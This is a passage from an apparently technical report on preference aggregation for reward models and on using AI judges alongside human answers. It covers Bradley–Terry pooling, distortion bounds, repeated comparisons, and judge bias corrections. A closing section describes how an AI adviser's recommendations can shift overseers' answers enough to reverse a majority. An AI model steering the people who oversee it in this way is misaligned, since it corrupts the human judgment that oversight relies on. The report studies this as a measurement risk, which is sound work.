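Both collectors had to know whom to ask, and fixing the question policy in advance takes away much of what they could learn along the way. The policy would specify how each set of answers determines the next question, in what order to approach people, how to break ties, and the tolerance. The collector could then no longer change the policy after seeing early answers, and anyone with the records could check that she had followed it. Fixing the policy does much less harm than fixing the questions themselves, because a fixed policy can still respond to the answers. Fixing the questions raises the distortion in the example from the order of 10 to the order of 500.

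Fixing the policy for choosing questions in advance would not stop someone who can already predict the answers from choosing a policy that suits her. Publishing the policy and then drawing lots for the order in which people are asked makes this harder. Ties also need to be broken by lot, because all options start with the same maximum regret and the tie-breaking rule decides which one the first questions are about. People could still influence the list of options, the membership of the group and the voting rule, and no rule for choosing questions can correct for that.

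## Does a stable reward model mean that the group's choice is settled?

Developers rarely choose a voting rule before fitting a reward model. They pool everyone's answers, fit one set of scores, and may decide they have enough data when more answers no longer change the scores. But if people want different things, the scores can stabilize with one option ranked first even though most people prefer another, and collecting more answers only makes the developer more confident in that ranking.

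### Sixty against forty

Suppose 60% of overseers slightly prefer A (a score difference of 0.5) and 40% strongly prefer B (a difference of 3). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 62% of the time and the second group 5%. A's share of the pooled answers is therefore 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 39%. A collector who asks each person once and stops when one option is eight votes ahead picks B 97% of the time, after 35 answers on average. Requiring a larger lead makes B even more likely to win.

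More than a third of the votes for B come from people who prefer A. If nobody made mistakes, A would win with 60% of the vote. A would also win, with 53%, if people answered carefully enough to quadruple every score difference. The winner therefore depends on both what people want and how consistently they answer.

Each person moves the pooled share by her chance of choosing A minus one half. That is +0.12 for a weak supporter of A and −0.45 for a strong supporter of B, so the second person counts 3.7 times as much, although her score difference is six times as large. No preference, however strong, can count for more than 0.5. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example where this limit decides the result. If 70% of people prefer A by 1 and the other 30% prefer B, A wins the pooled vote no matter how strongly the 30% prefer B.

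| Preferences | Majority | Higher average score | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 0.5, 40% prefer B by 3 | A | B | B, with 61% |
| 70% prefer A by 1, 30% prefer B by 30 | A | B | A, with 51% |
| 55% prefer A by 0.1, 5% prefer A by 30, 40% prefer B by 2 | A | A | B, with 61% |

In the last row, B wins although A has both the majority and the higher average.

### Should strength of preference count?

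*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students. Leaving the grant out helps these customers slightly but seriously harms students who need it to afford college. A majority vote gives these two interests equal weight, which seems wrong.

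Aouad and colleagues defend average utility with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Roughly, if individuals and the group all choose rationally under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent whenever every individual is, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights, so someone still has to decide how one person's utility compares with another's.

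Majority rule avoids that comparison. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, it is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single changed vote break a tie. It also limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to counting how strongly people feel, warn that catering to those people could be dangerous.

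A Bradley–Terry score difference measures how consistently someone answers rather than how much they care. An expert who spots a factual error every time will seem to have a strong preference, even if she doesn't care much about the error. Someone who cares deeply but finds the responses hard to compare will seem almost indifferent. People can also exploit this. A weak supporter of A raises her influence from 0.12 to 0.5 by always answering "A".

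Both targets are defensible, but the pooled result is harder to defend because the weight it gives to strength depends on the amount of noise.

### What the fitted scores measure

With more than two options, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, which here means an option's average chance of being preferred to the others. The theorem allows any "hidden context", their term for whatever affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave it. It has these conditions:

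- There is a finite list of options and an unlimited number of answers.
- The collector draws every pair equally often.
- The fit can give each option any score, with a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite.

A real reward model violates the last condition because it computes scores from shared features, so the theorem describes it only approximately.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all 69 pairwise answers from the 23 voters in Conitzer and colleagues puts C first, B second and A last, as Borda does. If the collector asks the same voters only "A or B?" and "B or C?", the fit reverses that ranking, because majorities prefer A to B and B to C. In both cases, repeating the survey in a large population with the same preferences would give stable scores. Active selection deliberately asks some pairs more often than others, so it can change which group choice the scores represent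 as well as how quickly they settle.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order by average utility if each person's departures from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, with a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Real preferences are unlikely to meet the first two conditions. Someone who dislikes one long response probably dislikes other long ones too, and some responses divide people much more than others.

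To detect the problem, they propose distributional preference learning, which fits a range of scores to each response instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's dataset, in which some people judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The response itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A low percentage is a useful warning, though it could come from either real disagreement or individual inconsistency.

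### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what a developer loses by training on pooled comparisons. Each person's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1, and a number β sets how sharply utility affects her choices. At β = 5, she picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method selects, in the worst case over all populations. (The earlier distortion results used distances and had no random noise.)

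If each person answers once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited people, when there are many options. At β = 5 this is 2.5. To see why, suppose 20% of people value A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The few strong votes for A balance the many weak votes against it, so every pair splits almost exactly 50–50. A's average utility is 0.20 and every other option's is 0.08, but nothing in the answers distinguishes A from the rest. If the 80% cared slightly more, A would lose narrowly to everything, and a collector with enough answers would reject the best option with great confidence.

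The Borda rule can do worse than this limit, but its distortion never exceeds the square of the limit (6.4 at β = 5). Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons.

The gap widens when training also has to keep the policy close to the original model, as in RLHF. In one of their constructions, most people like response C best and mildly like A, while a tiny minority loves B. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. A and B usually lose to it, but the minority's votes make B win slightly more often than A, so the reward model scores B above A. If the original model almost never writes C, the trained model can't write it often either. Training then favours B over A, although A has the higher average utility. The loss can grow exponentially with β, whereas Nash learning keeps its guarantee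 here.

These are worst cases, and the last one arises only when the compared responses differ greatly from what the original model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses match the model's own. They also note that Chatbot Arena fits the same kind of model to its votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. They prove that for some ways of choosing pairs, the loss has no upper limit at a given β.

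### A fix that needs symmetry

No method can recover average utility in every population from one answer per person, but Aouad and colleagues show that one can recover the order of the options by average utility if disagreement is symmetric. Disagreement is symmetric when people are as likely to be above the average by a given amount as below it. The option that wins most of the answers on a pair then has the higher average utility. Their sign estimator picks the scores that agree with as many individual answers as possible, whereas the usual method fits them to the percentage of answers each option wins.

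With only two options, the sign estimator and the usual fit always pick the same one, because both follow the pooled majority. The sign estimator therefore wouldn't help the strongly opposed 30% in the second row of the table, where preferences are far from symmetric. It helps when one reward model has to fit many pairs at once, because the usual fit then gives people with strong preferences too little weight for how strong those preferences are. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, this weight falls in inverse proportion to the strength of the preference, so a person's influence levels off at a constant. The formula therefore doesn't support their claim that the usual fit ignores the most decided people altogether in the limit.

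They tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each one, using a summary of a real American's answers to about 500 questions, and judged 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The usual fit disagreed with the simulated population's average utility on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. It is encouraging that the sign estimator did better even though the simulated preferences were not exactly symmetric. But one language model produced all of these preferences, so they may not differ from one another in the ways that real people's do.

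The estimator also converges slowly. The proven bound on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the bound takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times for most estimates.

### Why ask the same person again?

Consider a second population, in which 20% of people prefer A by 6 and 80% prefer B by about 1.15. Asked once each, they choose A 39% of the time, just like the original 60–40 population. Yet the two populations are opposites:

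| | 60% prefer A by 0.5, 40% prefer B by 3 | 20% prefer A by 6, 80% prefer B by 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | A | B |
| Higher average score | B | A |
| Choose A when asked once | 39% | 39% |
| Choose A four times out of four | 9% | 20% |

Adjusting the 1.15 slightly makes the two 39% shares exactly equal. If the collector gets one answer from each person, the answers then have the same distribution in both populations, however many people she asks. Whether she wants the majority's choice or the higher average, A is right in one population and B is right in the other. To keep the risk of error at 5% in both, she can name each option at most 5% of the time, so any valid rule must leave the result undecided at least 90% of the time. A confidence sequence around the 39% is still valid, but it estimates that share, not which option the group prefers.

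If answers from the same person are independent, asking about 100 people the same question four times each would be enough to tell which of the two populations they came from. Asking 100 new people once each would not help distinguish the populations.

*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) works out how many repetitions are necessary in general. Let p be one person's chance of choosing A on a given task. From one answer per person, we can learn the average of p across people. Two answers also give us the average of p², and d answers give us the averages of all powers up to p^d. But the average utility difference is the average of log(p/(1−p)) divided by β, and the average of that logarithm depends on every power of p. For any d, there are two populations that we can't distinguish from d answers per person but that have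 opposite average preferences, though the differences get smaller as d grows.

The necessary number of repetitions grows only as log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. A simple method estimates each person's utility difference, cuts off impossible values and averages the results. This method can need far more repetitions, 1/Δ² per person, because cutting off values biases the estimates and asking more people doesn't remove the bias.

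One of the better methods replaces the estimate for a person who chooses A in w out of d answers with

(1/β) × (H(w) − H(d − w)), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0

With β = 1, a person who chooses A four times out of five gets a value of 1.08, and one who chooses it all five times gets 2.28. The usual log-odds would be 1.39 and infinity. Each person's value is a poor estimate of her own preference, but the errors nearly cancel when the values are averaged, and the remaining bias shrinks exponentially as d grows.

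The logarithmic expression omits a constant that depends heavily on β. According to the paper's bound, 11 repetitions bring this method's bias below 0.02 when β = 1, but about 330 are needed when β = 5. The collector learns the strength of people's preferences from their slips, and has to wait a long time to see one if people are very consistent.

Another of Aiyer and Shao's methods draws the number of repetitions at random for each person. Long series are rare and get extra weight when they occur. The average number of repetitions stays below a constant however small the gap Δ is, and in one set of simulations it was between 1 and 2.24. The maximum number still grows as log(1/Δ), and the number of people still grows roughly as 1/Δ².

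All of this requires a person's repeated answers to be independent, but people remember what they said. Gölz and colleagues allow for the possibility that someone asked twice just repeats their first answer, in which case the second adds no information. Waiting a few days before asking again, as in the study of chatbot memory, should help. Existing datasets are of little use here. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, usually on different prompts.

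### What a few answers can reveal about a population

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, and that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences.

They describe each response by a list of d features, and each person by a list of weights on those features. A person's utility from a response is the weighted sum of its features. Each question compares two responses, and the difference between their features is a direction in feature space. Suppose the collector asks one person about directions drawn uniformly at random, replaces a direction with zero unless the person prefers the first response, and averages the results. By symmetry, the average points in the direction of the person's weights. If the collector instead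 asks many people one question each, the same calculation gives the population's average weights, up to a known constant.

This doesn't contradict Gölz and colleagues, because Ge and colleagues make two strong assumptions. They assume that everyone's weight vector has the same length, so nobody cares more than anyone else overall, and that the collector can ask about every direction. If people barely prefer A to B, many of them will change their answer when the direction of the question changes slightly, so answers to nearby questions reveal how strong the preference is, which a single pair can't show. The equal-length assumption also settles part of the ethical argument, since it gives everyone the same total influence while letting them care more about one feature than another.

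One comparison per person can't reveal how much people disagree. If half the population wants the exact opposite of the other half, every question splits 50–50, whatever they disagree about. Asking each person two questions solves this, because the collector can see which answers go together. She needs this information to avoid options that some people love and others hate, or to choose a set of responses that serves different groups.

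| Target | Conditions | Answers needed per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that A wins | Random sample | 1 |
| Order by average utility | Symmetric disagreement | 1 |
| Average utility | Linear, equal total strength, every direction available | 1 |
| Spread of utilities | Same as the row above | 2 |
| Order by average utility | Bradley–Terry noise with known β, independent repeats | order log(1/Δ) |

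Information that can be recovered in principle can still require answers from a very large number of people. For average weights, the number of people grows as d/ε², where d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error. With the 2,880 features that Aouad and colleagues used and an error of 0.1, that is 288,000 people, ignoring constants. Finer details of the distribution require far more people if each person answers only two questions. With ten features and the same error, the proven bound for the third-order averages, which describe how lopsided the disagreement is, is on the order of 10¹³ people, again ignoring constants. Asking each person three questions reduces the bound to the order of 10⁴.

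Ge and colleagues also consider asking each person whether their preference is stronger than a set threshold. For almost any threshold, one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution, although they don't bound the number of people needed. Developers who reduce graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" discard information that might have helped identify this distribution.

### Whose choice is it?

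All these results describe the population the collector sampled. In the college example, suppose richer students prefer other content by 0.5 and poorer students prefer the Pell Grant information by 3. If 80% of the customers who answer are richer, the grant information narrowly loses with 49% of the pooled votes. But if the chatbot is meant for a population in which 60% are richer, the grant information should win with 61%. Collecting more answers from the same customers would only make the collector more confident in the wrong result.

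If the collector has recorded each student's family income, she can correct the proportions by weighting each poorer student's answer by 2 and each richer student's by 0.75. The unequal weights make 1,000 answers about as informative as 800 from a sample with the right proportions. The correction works only if the poorer students who answered resemble the poorer students who didn't.

She must also decide whether to give equal weight to each person or to each answer. On a website where anyone can vote as often as they like, weighting answers equally gives someone who votes a hundred times a hundred times the influence of someone who votes once. That makes sense if the aim is to improve the average conversation, since heavy users have more conversations, but not if each person is supposed to count equally.

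Paid annotators, paying customers and the people a system affects are three different groups, and the third is much harder for a developer to survey. Students whose families can't afford the college chatbot, for example, are not among its customers. The developer would have to find these students and ask them, because no weighting of the customers' answers can show what they would have chosen.

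## Can AI predictions replace some human answers without voiding the stopping rule?

The people a developer most needs to hear from can be the hardest to survey, but a language model can predict their answers in seconds. These predictions can't prove that an option is certain to win, but they can reduce the number of human answers needed to estimate a win rate, provided that people also answer a random sample of the same questions. In a study designed to measure this reduction, the largest for win rates between chatbots was about a quarter.

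### Predictions and certain winners

In the earlier example of nine overseers, five put response A above both B and C. The Borda result is open because the other four could still rank B first and A last. Suppose an AI system predicts, with 99% confidence, that each of the four prefers A to B. All four could still prefer B, so B could still win by up to 3 points and A is not yet a necessary winner. A collector who treated the four predictions as answers would stop and call the result certain. Even if the 99% is accurate and the errors are independent, there is a 4% chance that at least one prediction is wrong.

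Predictions can still help her decide whom to ask. Suppose the other four do rank A last. To prove that A is the Condorcet winner, she has to find all five of A's supporters. If she approaches people in random order, this will take 8.3 people on average. With a correct list of predicted supporters, she will question only five. If the list is wrong, she may have to question all nine, but the result is still correct because she counts only real answers. Shah and Yu found that the shortest proofs often rely on the winner's supporters, whom their method couldn't identify, so predictions might help it avoid some unnecessary questions.

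The same applies to choosing pairs. In the example with 101 options, the collector used 16,600 comparisons to look for an opponent that clearly beats each losing option, searching separately for each one, and 4,800 to confirm those defeats. Perfect predictions would remove most of the search comparisons, but the collector would still need all 4,800 confirming ones.

### Correcting the AI's average

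A prediction can do more when the collector wants an average, such as the share of people who prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. Suppose an AI judge has compared the two chatbots' answers to n prompts, and people have judged a random sample of k of these pairs. Then

estimate = AI average over all n pairs + average of (human answer − AI answer) over the k pairs

For example, the AI judge picks chatbot A in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 500, it picks A in 69% and people pick A in 57%. The judge is 12 points too favourable to A, so subtracting 12 points from 70% gives an estimate of 58%.

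This estimate is unbiased however biased the judge is. The expected gap between human and AI answers in a random sample equals the gap over all the pairs, so the correction cancels, on average, the error in the AI average. If the judge's scores were all 20 points higher, the AI average would rise by 20 points and the correction would fall by 20.

Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, give the AI's answers an adjustable weight α:

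estimate = human average over the k pairs − α × (AI average over the k pairs − AI average over all n pairs)

Setting α to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. The best α is the covariance of the human and AI answers divided by the variance of the AI answers. With this α, the variance that matters falls from the variance of the human answers to 1 − ρ² times that variance, where ρ is the correlation between human and AI answers.

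Suppose people are split about evenly, so each human answer has a variance of 0.25. An ordinary 95% interval of ±3 points takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.03² = 1,067 human answers. If ρ² is 0.5, the remaining variance is 0.125, and the same interval takes 534. With 10,000 AI-judged pairs, it takes about 560, because the AI's average over those pairs also has sampling error.

Halving the number of answers requires a good judge. If people are evenly split and the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

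| Judge agrees with people | Human answers saved | Human answers needed for ±3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 6% | 1,006 |
| 75% | 25% | 800 |
| 85% | 49% | 544 |
| 95% | 81% | 203 |

The AI judge that Melikidze and colleagues used agreed with people 62.7% of the time, which would save only about 6% under these assumptions. If the weight α were fixed at 1, a judge that agrees with people 62% of the time would raise the variance from 0.25 to 0.38, so the collector would do better to ignore it.

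Zhou and colleagues needed up to 12.2% fewer human answers with an off-the-shelf judge, and up to 24.8% fewer with a judge fine-tuned on existing human answers about other models. A collector can estimate ρ² from a small number of human answers to find out early whether the judge is worth using. Estimating α and the win rate from the same answers introduces a small bias, which was negligible in their tests.

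### Checking after every answer

These intervals assume a fixed number of human answers, so a collector who wants to stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough needs a confidence sequence instead. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show how to build one around predictions, although their answers come from a language model rather than from people. They estimate a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of N test questions, using older models' results to predict which questions it will get right. Each time they test the new model on a question, they calculate

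score = average prediction over all N questions + (result − prediction for this question) / (N × q)

where q is the probability with which they selected the question. The expected score equals the model's true accuracy, whatever the predictions are. The confidence sequence then comes from a gambler's bets against every candidate accuracy, just as it earlier came from bets against every possible share of the vote. A collector could place the same bets with a person's answer in place of the test result.

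These intervals stay valid when the predictions are bad, but they narrow more slowly. Very uneven selection also slows the narrowing. A question with a tenth of the usual selection probability gets ten times the usual weight if selected, so the gambler has to bet cautiously to avoid going into debt. When the candidate value is 50%, the largest safe bet in one direction is about a seventh of what it would be under equal selection. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than their adaptive rules, and Oh and colleagues found the same for preference training.

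Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, do use human answers. Items arrive one at a time, and several cheap AI judges assess each one. The software then decides at random, with a known probability π, whether to ask a person as well. In a simplified version of their method, the score for an item is

- the prediction, if nobody is asked
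- the prediction + (human answer − prediction) / π, if somebody is

Suppose the prediction is 0.7, the person would answer 0, and the probability π of asking her is 0.2. The score is 0.7 if nobody asks her and 0.7 − 0.7/0.2 = −2.8 if somebody does. The average is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × (−2.8) = 0, which is her answer. The full method also learns from earlier items how much weight to give the predictions, and it bets on the scores as before.

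People should judge the items on which human answers are hardest to predict, which may not be the items on which the AI judges are uncertain or disagree. In theory, the best probability of asking a person about an item is proportional to the standard deviation of the human answer, given the AI judges' outputs. In simulations, Gao and colleagues' learned rule used 10.4% fewer human answers than choosing items uniformly at random. Choosing items by the AI judges' uncertainty did about as well as uniform choice, and choosing them by the judges' disagreement did markedly worse.

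In simulations by Gao and colleagues, the intervals covered the true value at least as often as they were designed to, even when the judges all leaned the same way, made highly correlated errors, or all failed together on about 8% of items.

They also tested the method on 10,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often the choices of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, matched people's. The true rate was about 62%. Three cheaper models supplied the predictions. The method needed about 870 human answers to reach an interval 0.10 wide, 21% fewer than the best alternative. It needed about 1,970 to reach a width of 0.07 (roughly ±3.5 percentage points), which no other method reached within the limit of about 2,000 answers.

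The main comparisons are with other methods that use AI predictions, so they don't show how many answers the predictions save. By a rough calculation, the simple betting scheme that spreads its bets evenly would need about 2,600 answers to reach a width of 0.07 with human answers alone, so the predictions appear to save about a quarter. Better betting schemes would probably reduce that advantage. But if the collector had fixed the number of answers beforehand and looked only once, about 740 human answers would have been enough without AI. In this case, being able to stop at any time adds far more answers than the predictions save.

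### Which items people must judge

The guarantee of Gao and colleagues depends on how the collector selects items for people to judge:

- She selects items at random and records each item's probability of selection before seeing the human answer.
- The probability may depend on the AI's judgments and on earlier human answers, but not on the answer she is about to collect.
- Every item has at least some fixed minimum probability of selection.
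- The items are independent draws from a population that doesn't change.
- The human answers are the truth she wants to estimate. Gao and colleagues leave noisy and inconsistent annotators to future work.

The minimum probability rules out the common shortcut of trusting the AI when it is confident and sending people the rest. Suppose an AI judge is confident that A is better on 60% of items, but people agree on only 80% of those. If people see only the other 40% of items, the collector will overstate A's share by 0.6 × 20 = 12 points, however many answers she collects. If she also sends people a random 5% of the confident items and counts each correction 20 times, the bias disappears. These large weights make the estimate noisier, so a higher minimum may be worth the extra human answers.

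People who don't reply can also break the conditions. If an item has a 20% chance of selection but half the people asked skip it, the collector gets an answer only 10% of the time. Dividing by 0.2 then gives the correction half the weight it should have. Adjusting for the average response rate doesn't fix this if people mainly skip the items on which they disagree with the AI.

The corrected estimate is still a pooled share, so it has the usual weaknesses of pooled answers. An overall correction can also miss errors that cancel out. If the AI overstates A's share by 10 points in one half of the population and understates it by 10 in the other, the overall correction is zero and both groups' figures stay wrong. A collector who wants results for each group has to sample and correct each group separately.

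### Active selection can expose a judge's bias

A judge can be right on average and still bias a reward model that learns from selected pairs. Suppose a judge always gives the longer response a 70% chance of being better. People prefer the longer response 60% of the time for casual questions and 80% of the time for technical ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the judge is calibrated, because people prefer the longer response 70% of the time overall. But an active rule might select casual questions 80% of the time. People would then prefer the longer response in 64% of the selected pairs, while the judge would still predict 70%. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would learn to overvalue length.

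Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, deal with this by modelling the judge's bias together with people's preferences. They assume that the log-odds of the judge's choice equal the log-odds of a person's choice plus a bias that depends on a few features of the pair. Their selection rule then uses

useful information = A − C²/D

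In the version with one preference weight and one bias weight, A is the apparent information about people's preferences, D is the information about the judge's bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. If a set of pairs has A = 10, D = 5 and C = 6, the useful information is only 2.8. Another set with A = 8, D = 5 and C = 1 gives 7.8, but a rule that ignored the judge's bias would choose the first set. The full rule also gives priority to the preference weights that most affect the trained policy.

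They tested this on recorded Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 judges, combining 32 to 512 human answers with 256 to 1,024 AI judgments. Regret is the loss from using the learned policy instead of one based on a larger set of human answers:

| How the pairs for the judge were selected | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain outcome | 13.42 | 57.10% |
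| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same design, ignoring judge bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The cleanest test of bias adjustment compares the last row with the design that ignores judge bias, and the last row has 29.1% less regret. The poor result for uncertain pairs is harder to attribute to judge bias, because choosing near-ties also did badly in some of the earlier experiments. The accuracy figures also call for caution, because the design that allows for judge bias correctly predicted only 0.05 percentage points more human choices than random selection did.

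Du and colleagues also learned the form of the judges' bias from 8,575 earlier pairs with both human and AI answers, and they don't count these pairs towards the budgets. In their simulations, the method did worse than the design that ignores judge bias when it had too little of this earlier data. A new project would therefore need many human answers before it could safely replace any, and its results would depend on having the right model of bias, which random audits don't need.

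### Position bias and calibration to people

AI judges often favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. In Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, each judge has a list of scores and a position effect b:

log-odds of picking A over B = A's score − B's score + b if A comes first, or − b if A comes second

Suppose A's score is 1 point higher than B's and b is 2. The judge picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% when it comes second. If a developer always shows A second, B appears clearly better.

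The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. Here this gives A 61%, which correctly favors A but is below the 73% A would get without the position effect. The averages also don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. If B is 1 point better than C, averaging gives log-odds of 0.45 for A over B and 0.45 for B over C. Under the model, these should add up to 0.90 for A over C, but the actual average gives 1.05. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate b separately for each judge and remove it before combining the judges' scores.

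Removing the position effect shows what the judges prefer, which may not be what people prefer. DIAL next uses a small number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' consensus. In the simplest version, people's scores are a multiple of the consensus scores, so DIAL estimates only one number. Ranking 20 chatbots from human answers alone requires estimating 19 numbers. With n human comparisons, the expected excess prediction loss is about 1/(2n) with the consensus and 19/(2n) without it.

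This advantage doesn't last if the consensus is wrong. Suppose the best multiple of the consensus still has an excess loss of 0.01, because people care about something the judges miss. More human answers can't remove that loss, and beyond about 900 comparisons the collector would do better without the judges. DIAL tries to avoid this by adjusting how much it relies on the judges, based on how well each setting predicts human answers left out of the fit.

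Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three sets of chatbot comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit needed at least 800 human answers to give finite scores in every trial. DIAL's ranking agreed strongly with a held-out human ranking with far fewer human answers. With only 2,000 AI judgments, the adaptive version of DIAL improved as human answers increased, but a version that relied fully on the AI judges barely did.

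These savings are large, but DIAL does not provide a stopping rule. Its intervals are not designed for repeated checking, and the proof that they are valid requires a fixed weight on the judges' answers. The adaptive version chooses that weight from the data. DIAL also treats all human answers as coming from one list of scores. Cai and colleagues leave differences between people to future work, and in their checks, the shared adjustment failed for some subgroups.

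### Predicted votes

The most favourable evidence for predicting people's preferences comes from politics. In his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used 8,719 pairwise choices that 267 volunteers in Brazil made among 67 policies from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. He fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as their age, education and political orientation, then tested how well the models predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of details.

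The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, correctly predicted 76.7% of the choices, and three others predicted between 69% and 71%. These models are old, so current ones might do better. The tested models also captured more than party loyalty. When left-wing volunteers chose one of the left-wing candidate's policies, every language model predicted this at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for assuming that they always choose his policies over others.

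To estimate the whole group's preferences, Gudiño-Rosero took a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, and calculated how often each policy won its comparisons. These win rates explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted answers for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

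This measure can miss errors that matter for a stopping rule. It is a squared correlation, so it would still be 100% if the predictions moved every win rate halfway towards 50%. It also covers all 67 policies, and a high value doesn't show that the top policy is the right one or how likely an error is.

All six models also predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices better than those of people without a degree, even after Gudiño-Rosero had balanced the groups in the training data. If the errors favour particular policies, adding more predictions for the groups that are harder to predict will only repeat those errors.

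Even a model with no such gap can miss differences between people with the same demographic profile. Suppose 60% of a population has one profile, and 55% of these people prefer A. The other 40% has another profile, and 90% of them prefer B. A model that predicts the most likely answer for each profile gives A 60% of the votes, when only 37% of people prefer A. The wrong option wins, even though the predictions are right for 69% of people, which is about as accurate as three of the models in the Brazilian study.

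The favourable and unfavourable results are therefore hard to compare directly, because the studies had different targets:

| Study | What the researchers estimated | Measure of success | Intervals valid after every answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Win rate between two chatbots | Human answers saved | No |
| Gao and colleagues | An average human answer, such as agreement with a judge | Human answers needed for a given interval | Yes |
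| Du and colleagues | A reward model | Regret of the resulting policy | No |
| Cai and colleagues | Rankings of 5 to 20 chatbots | Match with a held-out human ranking | No |
| Gudiño-Rosero | Win rates of 67 policies | Correlation with the full group | No |

Predictions that fail as substitutes for human answers can still be useful with a correction. In the example with two profiles, the collector could ask a random sample of people and use the predicted votes only to reduce the variance. The best weight α is 0.45, and ρ² is about 0.21. By Lee's formula for a single planned test, to show that most people prefer B, she would need 156 human answers without the predictions and about 123 with them at the best weight. At a weight of 1, the predictions would increase the variance, and she would need about 172.

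## Do answers given with AI help still satisfy the assumptions of the stopping rule?

The corrections for AI predictions work only if people judge the sampled items without seeing the predictions. In the earlier example, an AI judge picked chatbot A in 70% of pairs, and people picked it 12 points less often. Suppose seeing the judge's choice before answering removes half of people's disagreements with it. The correction then shrinks to 6 points, and the estimate rises from 58% to 64%, even though people still gave every answer.

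Stopping rules assume that people's answers reflect their own judgment, that their errors are unrelated to one another, that their preferences stay fixed during questioning, and that the list of options doesn't change. An AI system can break all four assumptions by advising the people who answer, leading the questioning or writing the options. The evidence is uneven, because many of the experiments used questions with correct answers and none used a stopping rule.

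### How advice reverses a majority

Suppose 45% of overseers would choose A without help. An AI adviser recommends A to everyone, and a fifth of those who would have chosen B switch. The observed share for A is then 45% + 0.2 × 55% = 56%.

The collector uses Wald's test to tell a 55–45 split from a 45–55 one, so she stops at a 15-vote lead. She would pick B 95% of the time from unaided answers, but with aided answers she picks A 97% of the time, after about 118 answers on average. The test is working correctly, because most aided answers favour A, but the collector wanted to know what people would choose without advice. Even a much weaker adviser could reverse the result by switching only one in eleven of the people who would have chosen B.

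She can't detect an influence that everyone shares from the votes alone. If she knew that a fifth of B's supporters switch, she could recover the original share as (0.56 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 45%. To learn that fraction, she needs answers from people who received different advice or none.

### How often people follow wrong suggestions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on hard questions, from graduate-level science to whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The main comparison covers 122 questions on which the model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. One group answered alone, and another first saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The aided group adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong.

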